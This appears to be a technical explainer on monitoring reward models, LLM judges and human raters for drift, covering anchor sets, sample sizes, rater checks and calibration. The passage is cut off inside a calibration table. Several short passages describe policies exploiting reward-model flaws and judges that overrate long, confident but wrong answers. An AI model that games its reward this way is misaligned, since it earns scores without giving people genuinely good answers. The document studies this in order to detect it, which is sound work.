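# Monitoring and recalibrating reward models and evaluator scores over time

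## What reward models and evaluators measure, and what can change

Developers use scores to train and test AI language models. A score is a number, or a pass or fail, that represents the quality of an answer. An evaluator is anything that produces a score: a person who reads the answer, a language model prompted to grade it (an LLM judge), or a reward model, which is a neural network trained on human choices to give any answer a number. Companies use these scores to decide which behaviour to strengthen in training, which version of a model to release, and whether something has gone wrong after release. Monitoring an evaluator means checking at intervals whether its scores still match careful human judgement. Recalibrating it means correcting the scores, or the evaluator itself, when they no longer match.

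### From human comparisons to a training signal

Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), describes the standard form of RLHF in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good answers written by people. Raters then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model on their choices. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model, now called the policy, to make high-reward answers more probable. The second stage uses comparisons because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

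A rater's choice between two answers carries little information. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown, and that both may be wrong. Some interfaces also record how strongly the rater prefers it. An early Anthropic project used an eight-point scale, but reduced each rating to "A" or "B" before training the reward model.

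The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, turns such choices into numbers. It assumes that every answer has a hidden strength r, and that the chance of a rater choosing A over B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If their rewards differ by 1, the higher-scoring answer has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 2, it has an 88% chance. To train the reward model, developers take a language model, attach a small layer that outputs a single number, and minimise −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores one point above the rejected one. If it scores one point below, the loss is 1.31, and the update raises its score relative to the rejected answer's by a larger amount.

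Differences in reward therefore measure how consistently raters prefer one response to another, which is narrower than quality. If nine raters in ten choose A over B, the fitted difference is ln 9, or about 2.2. If six in ten do, it is about 0.4. A small improvement that every rater notices can therefore receive more reward than a large one that raters disagree about.

The policy then trains on this number, which is only a proxy for what people want. Left alone, the algorithm may find answers that score well because of flaws in the reward model. The usual brake is a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from its starting point, the reference model. Training maximises the average of

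reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

where β sets the strength of the brake. In practice the training code samples an answer from the policy, computes its log-probability under the policy and under the reference, and subtracts one from the other. Suppose the policy gives an answer twice the probability that the reference gives it. The log ratio is 0.69, and at β = 0.05 that answer costs 0.035 of reward.

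Many current training recipes omit this penalty. In *Lecture 10*, a 2026 talk on regularisation, Lambert gives the GLM-5 and Kimi K3 model families as examples. When Lambert's own team trained an agent for command-line tasks, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the team left it out of the final recipe. The justification for omitting the penalty is that rewards from automatic checks, such as unit tests, are much less prone to overoptimisation (training past the point where a higher proxy reward still brings higher true quality). This justification does not apply when the reward comes from a learned model or an LLM judge. Where the penalty is used, some code subtracts it from the reward and some applies it elsewhere in the loss, so two curves labelled "reward" may plot different quantities.

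### The zero point of reward is arbitrary

Adding 5 to both r(A) and r(B) changes neither the difference between them nor any predicted choice, so both versions fit the comparison data equally well. Collecting more data doesn't help, because *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons, the estimated reward converges to the real one only up to an additive constant.

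If one reward model scores two answers 1.2 and 0.2, and another scores them −3.8 and −4.8, both predict that 73% of raters will choose the first answer. The five-point gap between their average scores, 0.7 and −4.3, doesn't reflect any difference in predicted preferences. If a team retrains its reward model and the average score jumps, it can't infer anything about its policy from the jump until both versions have scored the same answers.

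When raters only compare two answers to the same prompt, the arbitrary constant in the reward can differ from prompt to prompt. Adding 3 to every answer about billing, and nothing to answers about installation, changes no comparison in the data. A real network shares its parameters across prompts, so it is unlikely to shift scores this badly, but the training objective does not prevent it. If it happened, a week with more billing questions could raise the average reward by itself. A team can safely compare the rewards of two checkpoints (saved copies of the policy) if the same frozen reward model scores both on the same prompts, though a higher reward does not necessarily mean better answers.

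### LLM judges and human raters

An LLM judge needs no training on comparisons. It receives the question, the answer or answers, and written criteria, and returns a grade or a choice between two answers. The boundary between judges and reward models has blurred, since *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts generative models that write a critique before giving a score as reward models. The difference that matters for maintenance is that a reward model's scores change when somebody retrains it, while a judge's scores can change when somebody edits a prompt or when the company hosting the underlying model updates it.

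Judges now supply training rewards too. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), the judge reads an answer together with one criterion and outputs True or False. The answer earns that criterion's weight if the output is True, and zero otherwise. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) used the same version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to compute the training reward for factual questions and to grade a benchmark of short factual questions, so any error in that judge would have affected both the training and the test.

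Between training and release, evaluators help teams choose a checkpoint. Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book says that a common practice in fine-tuning is to train with several learning rates and keep the checkpoint that does best on a held-out set of evaluations. Release tests require more accurate scores because they compare a score with a threshold or with the previous product. If a judge scores two checkpoints half a point too high, a team can still use it to choose the better one, but the same judge could pass a product that should fail.

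After release, there are too many answers for people to check them all, so they share the work with LLM judges. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement at Netflix, where a language model writes short explanations of why a film or series might suit a viewer. LLM judges check every explanation before anyone sees it. If one fails, the system returns it to the generator with the judge's reason, and drops it after three failed retries. The judges check hundreds of thousands of explanations a week, while people label about 300. At least three raters label each of these, and the majority label serves as the reference.

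Human raters are also evaluators. They are the slowest kind, and teams check the other kinds against them. Lambert's chapter on preference data lists some of their tendencies, including judging an answer by its opening and preferring longer answers. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* notes that preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and have many dimensions that RLHF reduces to one number.

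### Four changes behind one average

This example and its figures are invented. A software company trains an assistant to answer customers' questions, using a reward model as the training signal. Each week the newest checkpoint answers 2,000 questions, and an LLM judge scores every answer from 0 to 1 against the company's standard. Human raters label a random 200 of them on the same scale. Over six weeks, the judge's average rises from 0.72 to 0.78, and the average reward in training rises from 1.4 to 2.3. The product manager wants to announce an improvement.

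Any single score has three parts:

score = true quality + systematic error + noise

True quality here means the average score careful raters would give if they applied the standard as written. Systematic error is what the evaluator consistently adds to or subtracts from that score, such as a bonus for length. Noise is the part of the evaluator's score that varies when the evaluation is repeated.

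Averaging deals with noise and with the luck of which questions came in. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, the average of 2,000 has a standard error of about 0.006, and a difference between two weeks has one of about 0.008. A rise of 0.06 is far outside that. (For the 200 human labels the standard error of a difference is 0.025, so the same rise would be only modestly convincing.) But averaging does nothing to systematic error, and 2,000,000 answers would not help. The rise to 0.78 could have come about in any of these ways:

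| What happened by week 6 | True quality, by the original standard | Systematic error | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, week 1 | 0.70 | +0.02 | 0.72 |
| The answers improved | 0.76 | +0.02 | 0.78 |
| The judge changed | 0.70 | +0.08 | 0.78 |
| The standard changed | 0.70 | +0.08 | 0.78 |
| The unchanged judge met answers it overrates | 0.70 | +0.08 | 0.78 |

Scores may rise because the answers have improved. For example, the assistant may have learned to ask which version of the software a customer runs before giving instructions. But the answers may be better only because the questions got easier, since any assistant will score higher in a week full of password resets.

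An evaluator change means that the same answer now gets a different score. In the example, the provider updates the model behind the judge without telling anyone. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured how large such effects can be by scoring about 1,500 assistant answers and 1,500 summaries twice, on scales from 0 to 1. Replacing the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised the average on eight of nine criteria by 0.02 to 0.07, which is enough to account for the entire rise in the example. Keeping the model but telling it to grade more strictly lowered the average on eight of the nine, by 0.04 to 0.15 for the assistant answers and by 0.10 to 0.23 for the summaries. The averages also understate how much individual scores changed. After the change of model, the old and new judges gave identical scores to only 63% to 84% of the items, depending on the criterion.

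The raters or the standard can change while the judge's model stays the same. Suppose the company stops deducting points for answers without a link to the manual, and gives the new guidelines to both the raters and the judge. Both will then score the same old answers higher. At Netflix, experts revise the labelling guidelines when a pattern of failures recurs, and Kong and colleagues note that each revision updates the raters and the judges together because they work from the same text. This is sensible, but it means that good agreement between judge and raters can't be used to detect a change in the standard. When the raters change but the guidelines don't, the scores diverge at first. For example, if a new contractor's staff are more lenient, the human average rises while the judge's stays the same until someone refits the judge to the new labels.

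Agreement loss is the hardest of the four to see because nobody has changed anything. The judge would still give last month's answers the same scores, but the policy has started to write long, confident, numbered instructions, which the judge overrates. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* warns, without measuring the effect, that weaker judges may pass very long but incorrect answers and that training will then exploit the mistake. The survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues reports more broadly that many reward models do worse when the subject, difficulty or reasoning format shifts, especially models that output only a number.

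Several of these changes can happen in the same month, and they can cancel. A stricter judge may hide a real improvement, so a flat average is no proof of stability. Mistakes in reading a single curve come easily even to careful teams. Kong and colleagues treat a sustained fall in the share of first drafts that pass as a sign of a worse generator rather than a drifting judge. A judge that had become stricter would lower the same share, so the reading is safe only while the weekly human labels show that the judge has held still. (They did, for the five weeks of the main test.)

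The rise in average reward from 1.4 to 2.3 is even less useful to the product manager than the judge's scores. Training pushes reward up, so a rise shows that the optimiser works. If the reward model was frozen, the rise is equally consistent with better answers and with the reward model agreeing less with human raters. If the team retrained the reward model during those six weeks, its zero point may also have moved, and if the new comparisons came from different raters or a revised standard, the reward now measures something different.

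### The order of the work

Separating these cases requires evidence from outside the score. The team first collects human reference labels and checks the raters, because every later step measures against those labels. Some of the labeled answers form an anchor set, a fixed set that the evaluator rescores at intervals. The team then uses the labels to convert raw scores into estimates of what people would say and to test the evaluator for particular biases. This provides the baseline that a control chart or sequential test needs to flag a change. After a change is flagged, the team looks for the cause before repairing the evaluator, because retraining too early may erase the evidence needed to find it. A reward model in active use needs these checks more often, since the policy it scores changes with every update. Some checks must also stay out of training entirely, or the policy will end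 up fitted to them as well.

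## Collecting human reference labels and checking the raters

To monitor an evaluator, a team needs two sets of human labels. One is the anchor set, whose labels stay fixed and which the evaluator rescores every week or month. The other is a fresh sample, drawn at random from the product's current answers and newly labeled by people.

The anchor answers stay the same, so if their scores move by more than random noise, the evaluator must have changed. Rescoring them takes no new human work. But anchors can't reveal agreement loss, because they contain no new kinds of answer. If the software company's anchors date from before its assistant wrote long, numbered instructions, the judge will keep giving them an average of 0.72 and will look stable. Only the fresh sample shows that the average gap on current answers (the judge's score minus the human label) has grown from 0.02 to 0.08.

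You can't identify the cause from a fresh sample alone either, because the gap would also grow to 0.08 if the provider updated the judge's model or if the raters became stricter by 0.06. That takes both sets and a check on the raters.

Two things can make an anchor set misleading. A judge may score the same answer slightly differently on different days, so the team should have it score the set several times at the start to learn how much the average varies when nothing has changed. The labels also reflect the standard in use when they were collected. If the company later stops deducting points for a missing link to the manual, the judge's scores will rightly move away from the old labels. The team then has to relabel the anchors under the new standard, and should keep the old labels under their own version number.

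### Choosing the anchors and keeping records

Anchors picked at random will mostly be ordinary, good answers, and a judge can change a lot without changing its scores for those. Suppose a new judge scores middling answers 0.10 lower than the old one did and all other answers the same. If 15% of the anchors are middling, the average score falls by 0.015, which is easy to miss. If half of them are, it falls by 0.05. Anchors should therefore cover the whole range of scores, with extra cases near any pass mark.

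Kong and colleagues enriched the labelled benchmark for Netflix's judges with failures. Its roughly 900 explanations came from three sources: expert-written examples with a known fault, examples that a language model wrote to be borderline, and ordinary system output. About 54% were failures, a far higher share than in real output. Every failing label came with a written reason. Because of the enrichment, agreement on the benchmark gives little information about how often the product goes wrong. Measuring that requires a random sample of real output.

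If the team picks anchor answers because the judge scored them highly, some will have scored high by chance, and the average will fall at the next scoring even if the judge hasn't changed. The team can avoid this by selecting on the human label instead, or by scoring the chosen set again and using the second set of scores as the baseline.

Anchors must also stay secret. If they end up in the judge's prompt as worked examples, or in the data for tuning its criteria, good agreement on them no longer proves much. Netflix adds its weekly human labels to the pool for tuning its judges. That is a sensible use of expensive labels, but a team that does the same needs separate anchors that it never uses for tuning. Raters shouldn't see anchors in training, because they may remember the official score.

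Products change, and after a year the anchors may cover features that no longer exist. Replacing them in batches is safer than replacing them all at once. A team with 400 anchors might replace 100 each quarter, after the judge has scored the outgoing and incoming answers in the same week. Otherwise a difference between the two batches could look like a change in the judge.

All of this depends on recording, with each evaluator score, the exact model version, the full prompt, the version of the criteria, the sampling settings (such as temperature, and how many outputs the system averaged), the date, and the policy checkpoint that wrote the answer. A provider's general model name doesn't identify the version, because the provider can point it at a new model. The raw output is worth keeping along with the extracted score. If a judge starts writing "8 out of 10" where it used to write "0.8",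 the extraction code may fail, and the result can look like drift.

Human labels need similar records of who gave the label, under which guidelines, at what time and point in the session, and in what order the answers appeared. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that the preference datasets open to outside analysis often have timestamps but don't reliably identify the rater, and usually omit time on task, breaks and what the rater saw earlier. Such data can't show whether a particular rater became more lenient by the end of a shift.

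### How many labels to collect

The number of labels depends on how small a change the team wants to catch. Suppose the gaps between judge and human have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the team wants to notice if the average gap moves by 0.05. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, counting both directions, and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real shift of that size (its "power"). The number needed is

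n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.2² / 0.05² = 7.84 × 0.04 / 0.0025 ≈ 125.4

or 126 labelled answers. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 sets the power. Because the shift enters as a square, catching one of 0.025 takes four times as many labels, about 502.

The calculation assumes the team already knows the normal gap precisely. If the team has to estimate that gap from one earlier week, both averages are noisy, and it needs 251 labels in each week. With 200 labels a week, the software company can reliably detect shifts of at least about 0.04 against a well-established baseline, and at least about 0.056 between two single weeks.

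The team needs fewer anchors because it compares each answer's score with that same answer's earlier score. If those changes have a standard deviation of 0.1, 32 anchors are enough to detect a shift of 0.05 in the average. Having several hundred lets the team measure shifts in different parts of the scale separately. Pass-or-fail comparisons require more labels. If the judge and humans agree on 90% of answers, the standard deviation of "agree or not" is 0.3, and detecting a five-percentage-point fall in agreement takes 283 labels.

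The formula also treats every label as independent, which is wrong when a few people do all the labelling. Suppose four raters produce the 200 labels, and raters in general differ in strictness with a standard deviation of 0.05. Having only four raters then adds a standard error of 0.05 / √4 = 0.025 to the average, compared with 0.014 from the 200 answers. Labelling 2,000 answers with the same four people would reduce only the 0.014. The raters' strictness cancels out in week-to-week comparisons as long as the same four people stay and remain equally strict, but not when the roster changes.

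### Weekly labelling at Netflix

Kong and colleagues describe one of the few deployed systems with published details. The weekly sample of about 300 explanations includes ones that passed the judges at once, ones that passed after revision, and ones that the system dropped. Without the dropped explanations, nobody would see the good ones that the judges had wrongly rejected. The team samples new titles more heavily because problems are most likely to appear there first. The proportions stay the same each week so that the team can compare weeks.

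A sample like this gives the wrong overall average unless the team weights each group by its share of everything generated. Suppose people pass 95% of the explanations that passed on the first try, 85% of the revised ones and 30% of the dropped ones, with 100 of each in the sample. The plain average is 70%. If the groups make up 60%, 20% and 20% of everything generated, the true pass rate is 0.6 × 95 + 0.2 × 85 + 0.2 × 30 = 80%.

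Against the raters' majority label, the team computes three measures for the judge: the share of bad explanations that it fails, the share of good ones that it passes, and the share of bad ones that it fails for the same reason as the human. It computes the same measures for each individual rater against the same majority. An alert goes off if the judge falls below

average of the raters − 2 × standard deviation of the raters

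on any measure, either in the whole sample or among new titles alone. If three raters score 0.94, 0.91 and 0.88, the average is 0.91, the standard deviation is 0.03, and the judge must reach 0.85.

Unlike a fixed threshold, this rule doesn't penalize the judge for a hard week, when people disagree more. But a careless rater can also increase the disagreement and make it easier for the judge to pass. If the three raters score 0.96, 0.90 and 0.78, the standard deviation rises to about 0.09, and the judge now passes at 0.70. Three raters are also very few for estimating a standard deviation.

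A smaller flaw puts the judge at a disadvantage, because each rater's vote helps decide the majority. If three raters and a judge are each independently right 90% of the time, a rater will agree with the majority 91% of the time and the judge only 88%.

During the five-week main test, the judges stayed within the limit on every measure, including on new titles. An alert would have triggered retuning of the judge's criteria, with a person reviewing the result before release. No alert came, so that response has never run in production, and the test can't show whether the rule would catch a real change in time.

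In the weekly reading, reviewers also kept finding problems that the agreement measures missed. Some explanations passed or failed depending on how confidently they were phrased. Comparisons between stand-up specials were another problem, because two shows can share the same tags but come from very different cultural settings. Other explanations met every criterion and were still confusing. These faults lie in the criteria, so a team that looks only at the agreement rate will miss them.

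### How raters go wrong

Everything so far treats the human label as correct. But raters are measuring instruments too, and they can be off in different ways. Severity is a constant tendency to score lower than careful raters would (a lenient rater has negative severity). Central tendency is a habit of avoiding both ends of the scale. Inconsistency means giving the same answer different scores on different occasions. This invented table shows each of them on three answers:

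| Careful score | Severe rater | Rater with central tendency | Inconsistent rater, on two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.05 and 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 and 0.45 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.80 and 0.60 |

Severity shifts every average by the same amount, so it doesn't affect a comparison between two models if the same people rate both. Central tendency makes progress look smaller. If a model really improves from 0.70 to 0.80, the rater in the third column records a rise from 0.60 to 0.65. Inconsistency mostly adds noise, so the team needs more labels to detect the same difference.

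Measuring how often two raters agree is the usual check, but it is a weak one. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020) argues that agreement statistics can't establish the amount or type of inaccuracy in a set of scores. For example, two equally lenient raters can agree perfectly even though both score too high. Exam boards have worked on this problem for decades, since they too must pay people to score free-form answers and compare the results across years.

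One of their tools is the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre set out in 1989. It estimates the quality of each answer and the severity of each rater at the same time. For a scale with ordered scores,

ln[P(score k) / P(score k − 1)] = θₙ − δᵢ − λⱼ − τₖ

Here θₙ is the quality of answer n, δᵢ is the difficulty of criterion i, λⱼ is the severity of rater j, and τₖ is how hard it is to get from score k − 1 to score k. For a single pass-or-fail criterion with δ and τ at zero, the chance of a pass is sigmoid(θ − λ), the same curve the Bradley-Terry model uses for comparisons. An answer with quality 1 passes 73% of the time with an average rater, 62% with a rater of severity 0.5, and 82% with a rater of severity −0.5.

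To track drift, the analyst estimates each rater's severity separately for each period, replacing λⱼ with λⱼₜ. To capture central tendency, the analyst also gives each rater their own steps τ, which lie further apart for a rater who avoids the extremes.

The model can separate rater leniency from answer quality only if each rater shares some answers with other raters and some answers are scored again in later periods. If one rater scores only billing answers and another only installation answers, a difference between their averages could come from either the raters or the topics. If no answer is scored in both March and September, the scores would be the same whether every rater became more lenient by 0.5 or every answer became better by 0.5.

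The basic model also assumes that a rater is equally severe on everything. If a rater is strict only with long answers, their single severity figure will depend on how many long answers they happened to get. The Center for Assessment notes that rater models are more complex than agreement statistics and still need more empirical research. A small team can get most of the benefit from simpler checks on the same shared answers.

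### Seeded answers and blind repeats

Exam boards commonly mix answers that experts have already scored into each rater's queue, without telling the rater which ones they are. They compare the rater's scores with the experts' and decide whether to retrain the rater, rescore their work or dismiss them. A team that records these differences over time can also keep a control chart for each rater.

Seeded answers work well when there is a right score. With preferences, careful people may disagree. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, worked out what follows from this. In their model, a rater considers a share η of the comparisons carefully and tosses a coin for the rest. If p is the chance that a careful rater prefers the first answer, and q is the chance that the expert does, then

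P(rater agrees with expert) = ½ + 2η(p − ½)(q − ½)

If p and q are both 0.95 for a pair, a fully careful rater agrees with the expert 90.5% of the time and a rater who guesses at random agrees 50% of the time, so a handful of such pairs will identify the one who is guessing. If p and q are both 0.6, the careful rater agrees only 52% of the time, so seeding such close calls is almost useless for finding careless raters.

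Liu and colleagues then asked how many labels an expert would have to inspect on real preference data, even under the best possible decision rule. For some of the data, they used the predictions of preference models in place of the real distribution of human opinion. Three of the four datasets required between 100 and 500 labels per rater to reduce errors to a reasonable level. The fourth needed far fewer because most of its comparisons were clear. They point out that a company with enough experts to inspect several hundred labels per rater every week could have the experts do the labelling.

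Their alternative, the blind repeat, is to give the rater some of the same comparisons again later and count how often the choice is the same. In their model this happens with probability ½ + η(1 − δ)/2, where δ is how often a careful rater still ends up guessing the second time. With δ at 0.1, a fully careful rater repeats 95% of choices and one who is careful 80% of the time repeats 86%. Distinguishing the two takes about 64 repeats, at the usual 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. If the raters are instead checked against an expert, on comparisons where p and q are both 0.7, the agreement rates are 58% and 56.4%, and distinguishing them takes about 7,500 comparisons.

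Blind repeats catch careless raters but miss those who are consistently wrong, such as a rater who always picks the longer answer. Seeded answers with a clear right score catch raters who score too harshly or have misread the guidelines, so a team needs some of each. Repeats should come long enough after the original that the rater has forgotten it.

### Rescoring old answers with today's raters

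Seeded answers and repeats check raters individually. A team that compares this year's labels with last year's also needs to know whether the raters as a group now score differently. Suppose the software company tested its old assistant in March and got an average human score of 0.70. It changed labelling contractors in July, and in September the new raters gave the new assistant an average of 0.75. The release test requires an improvement of at least 0.03, so the new assistant passes.

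Then somebody asks the new raters to score the old assistant's March answers, mixed in with the others:

| Average human score | March raters | September raters |
|---|---|---|
| Old assistant | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| New assistant | (never scored) | 0.75 |

The new raters are more lenient by 0.06. A fair comparison uses only the right-hand column, where the new assistant is no better than the old one and may be slightly worse. The September labelling could still have been careful throughout, with excellent agreement between the raters.

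The average score can rise even if no individual rater changes. If one contractor's raters score 0.10 higher than another's, and their share of the labels grows from 20% to 70%, the average rises by 0.05.

Exam boards call this rescoring of old answers trend scoring. The simplest way to use it, according to the Center for Assessment, is to treat the difference between the two groups' average scores on the same answers as the size of the drift and adjust for it. This makes the two sets of scores comparable, but it doesn't show which group was closer to the standard.

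When boards choose old answers to rescore, they often take equal numbers from each score level, so that rare scores are well represented, and then run a paired t-test on the old and new scores. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025), a report from the testing organisation ETS, shows that this can find drift where there is none. Its example has two possible scores, 1 and 2, and raters so unreliable that every rescoring is a coin toss, so the new scores average 1.5 whichever old answers are selected. If the old answers are 50 ones and 50 twos, the average stays the same. With 10 ones and 90 twos, it falls from 1.9 to 1.5, which looks like strong evidence that the raters have become stricter. With 80 ones and 20 twos, it rises from 1.2 to 1.5, and the raters look more lenient.

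Real raters are better than coin tosses, but the same thing happens to a smaller degree. An answer with a top score may have deserved it, or its rater may have been generous, so the next rater will on average score it a little lower. For the same reason, answers with very low scores will on average score a little higher the next time.

The remedy is to compare today's raters with a second set of raters from the original period. Among answers that first received a given score, the team looks at what a second rater gave them then, and what today's raters give such answers now. With invented figures:

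| First score in March | Second rater in March | September raters | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.58 | +0.05 |
| 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.77 | +0.05 |
| 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |

The raters became more lenient by 0.05 at every level. A team that compared the September scores only with the first March scores would see the top answers fall from 1.00 to 0.95 and conclude that the raters had become stricter.

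Donoghue and Sgammato combine the levels into one test by weighting the difference at each level by how common that score was originally, adding up the weighted differences, and dividing by the standard error of the sum. They compared methods in a simulation with 78,750 combinations of conditions, each run 1,000 times. The paired t-test raised far too many false alarms when the old answers came equally from each score level, but worked properly when the selection followed the original distribution of scores. The weighted test had a false-alarm rate of about 2% under every selection method. It detected real drift in 79% of cases on average, across samples of 50 to 1,000 answers and shifts of very different sizes. The main limitation, according to the report, is that the scores were artificial and had evenly spaced steps.

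AI teams should have at least two people independently score the reference answers in the original period and keep both scores, because nobody can recreate the second March score in September. The ETS report notes that the same problem arises when a board compares one version of an automated scorer with the next.

### Evidence that raters drift

Some raters' accuracy drifts more than others' within a session. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) studied CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which 2,571 crowd workers each sorted 200 small pictures into ten categories, such as cat or truck. The workers were right 94.9% of the time on average. Mou and colleagues found 18 workers whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between their first 100 pictures and their last 100. If every worker were steadily 95% accurate, chance would produce only one or two such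 falls.

Eighteen people are fewer than 1% of the workers, so large drift was rare in this short, easy task. But nine of the 18 had passed the dataset's attention checks, which were ten easy test items spread through the session. One worker passed nine of the ten, yet dropped to about 15% accuracy around pictures 100 to 120 before recovering completely. A lapse of that length can easily fall between ten checks spread over 200 pictures, and averaging a worker's accuracy over the whole session hides it too.

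The judgments of professionals doing harder work can shift much more. In a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms in a workshop (Alshabibi and colleagues, 2020, cited by Mou and colleagues), specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Judging an AI system's answers is a different task from both of these, so neither figure can be assumed to apply to it. The drift in these two tasks could be measured only because they have right answers.

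A preference rating can usually be checked only against the same person's other ratings. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, did this with two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, where people rate on 100-point scales. They counted how often one person rated two very similar items at least 15 points apart. This happened in 136 of 683 pairs (20%) in PRISM and 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

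The PluriHarms figure overstates how inconsistent raters are, because the similarity threshold was loose and four of the seven pairs of prompts differed in a way that should have affected the rating. The other three pairs differed only in wording, so they give a better estimate. On those pairs, people were within 15 points of their own earlier rating 71% of the time and more than 30 points away 17% of the time. One person gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help in dangerously overriding a nuclear reactor's controls.

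Ghafouri and colleagues also examined 44 cases from PRISM in which somebody rated an identical exchange twice and gave scores at least 15 points apart. One person gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" a 10, a 50 and a 100. These cases illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is, because the researchers selected them for the gap in scores.

Random inconsistency would average out over many raters, but a shift they all share would not. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that long exposure to distressing material, or other stressful working conditions, could push a whole group's preferences in one direction, for example towards answers that offer instant emotional support. Agreement between raters would stay high, and the reward model would learn the shifted preference. They present this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and acknowledge that most public evidence of strain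 comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with less from ranking answers. One way to look for a shared shift would be to have people who work under other conditions do the trend scoring.

### Telling error from disagreement

Two raters may disagree because one of them missed a false statement or misread the guidelines. But on many questions, careful people disagree because they want different things. A team that treats every disagreement as an error will throw away good labels and retrain raters unnecessarily.

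Blind repeats help to separate the cases. If a rater reverses a choice on the repeat, the original label contained little information. If both raters stand by their choices, the next step is to have them write down their reasons and compare these with the standard. The reasons may show that one rater broke a rule, or that the two understand a word differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person takes to mean informative and another takes to mean emotionally supportive. Repeats won't reveal this difference, because both raters can be consistent. The solution is to specify the intended meaning in the standard rather than retrain either rater.

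Replacing vague scoring rules with specific ones has raised agreement between raters by up to 30%. In one case reported by the Center for Assessment, the original rule for the top score required a "thorough and accurate" explanation with details that "clearly support" the argument. The revised rule was "Response includes the required concept and provides two supporting details." However, raters will also agree more if the new rule leaves out whatever was hard to judge, and an explanation with two details isn't always a good one. The Center says that a revised rule must still reflect the purpose and rigour of the question.

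Removing inconsistent raters is risky because it can change the reference labels. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. They may have thought harder about the question, but the way inconsistency is measured may also explain part of the difference, because somebody who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces a better reward model. They also found that demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so simple screening at the hiring stage would not work.

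Where the standard leaves room for taste, the team should keep every individual label, because a majority vote makes the result look more certain than it is. Suppose 60% of careful raters would prefer answer A. A panel of three will choose A about 65% of the time, so if the team repeated the labelling with new people, the "correct" label would be B in roughly one case in three. A judge that always chooses A would then appear to be wrong a third of the time, and tuning could not fix this. With a larger panel and the full split on record, the team can more reasonably expect the judge to give A a probability of about 0.6.

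## Converting scores into calibrated estimates of human judgement

An evaluator is calibrated when each score matches what people say on average at that score. For example, if a calibrated judge gives answer A a probability of 0.6, 60% of careful raters choose it. A team that knows how far its evaluator is from calibrated can correct the scores and then report the share of answers that people would pass instead of the share that the judge passed.

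For pairs of answers, a reward model is calibrated if raters prefer the first answer in 70% of the pairs where the model predicts a 70% chance of that, in 90% of the pairs where it predicts 90%, and so on for every prediction. For single scores, the condition is that answers with score s receive an average human score of s:

E[human score | evaluator's score = s] = s

A judge that scores from 0 to 1 can meet this condition, but a Bradley-Terry reward model can meet it only by accident, because its zero point is arbitrary. A reward of 1.4 doesn't correspond to any human rating until somebody collects ratings and fits a curve that maps rewards to them. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) points out that this leaves a team without a trusted threshold for accepting an answer. It proposes a reward model that outputs a probability for each rating on a fixed scale, trained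 partly on answers labelled good, normal or bad. Its main results measure accuracy at picking the better answer, not whether people would agree with the ratings.

A model can also be calibrated on pairs but badly miscalibrated on choices among three or more answers. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three answers that are equally likely to be the best. The model puts a third of its probability on the order 1-2-3, a third on 3-2-1, and splits the rest evenly among the other four orders. Its prediction for every pair is 50%, which is correct. But it gives the first answer a 42% chance of being the best, when the true figure is 33%. A team that uses a reward model to pick the best of several answers should therefore check its calibration on that task.

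### Measuring calibration

A reliability diagram is the usual way to plot calibration. The team sorts predictions into bins and, for each bin, plots the average prediction against how often the predicted outcome occurred. If the model is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal.

Suppose the software company has 200 pairs of answers, each with one rater's choice. For simplicity, the reward model makes only three different predictions:

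| Predicted chance that the rater agrees with the model | Pairs | Rater agreed | Prediction was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 60 | 36 (60%) | 0.05 too low |
| 0.70 | 80 | 52 (65%) | 0.05 too high |
| 0.90 | 60 | 45 (75%) | 0.15 too high |

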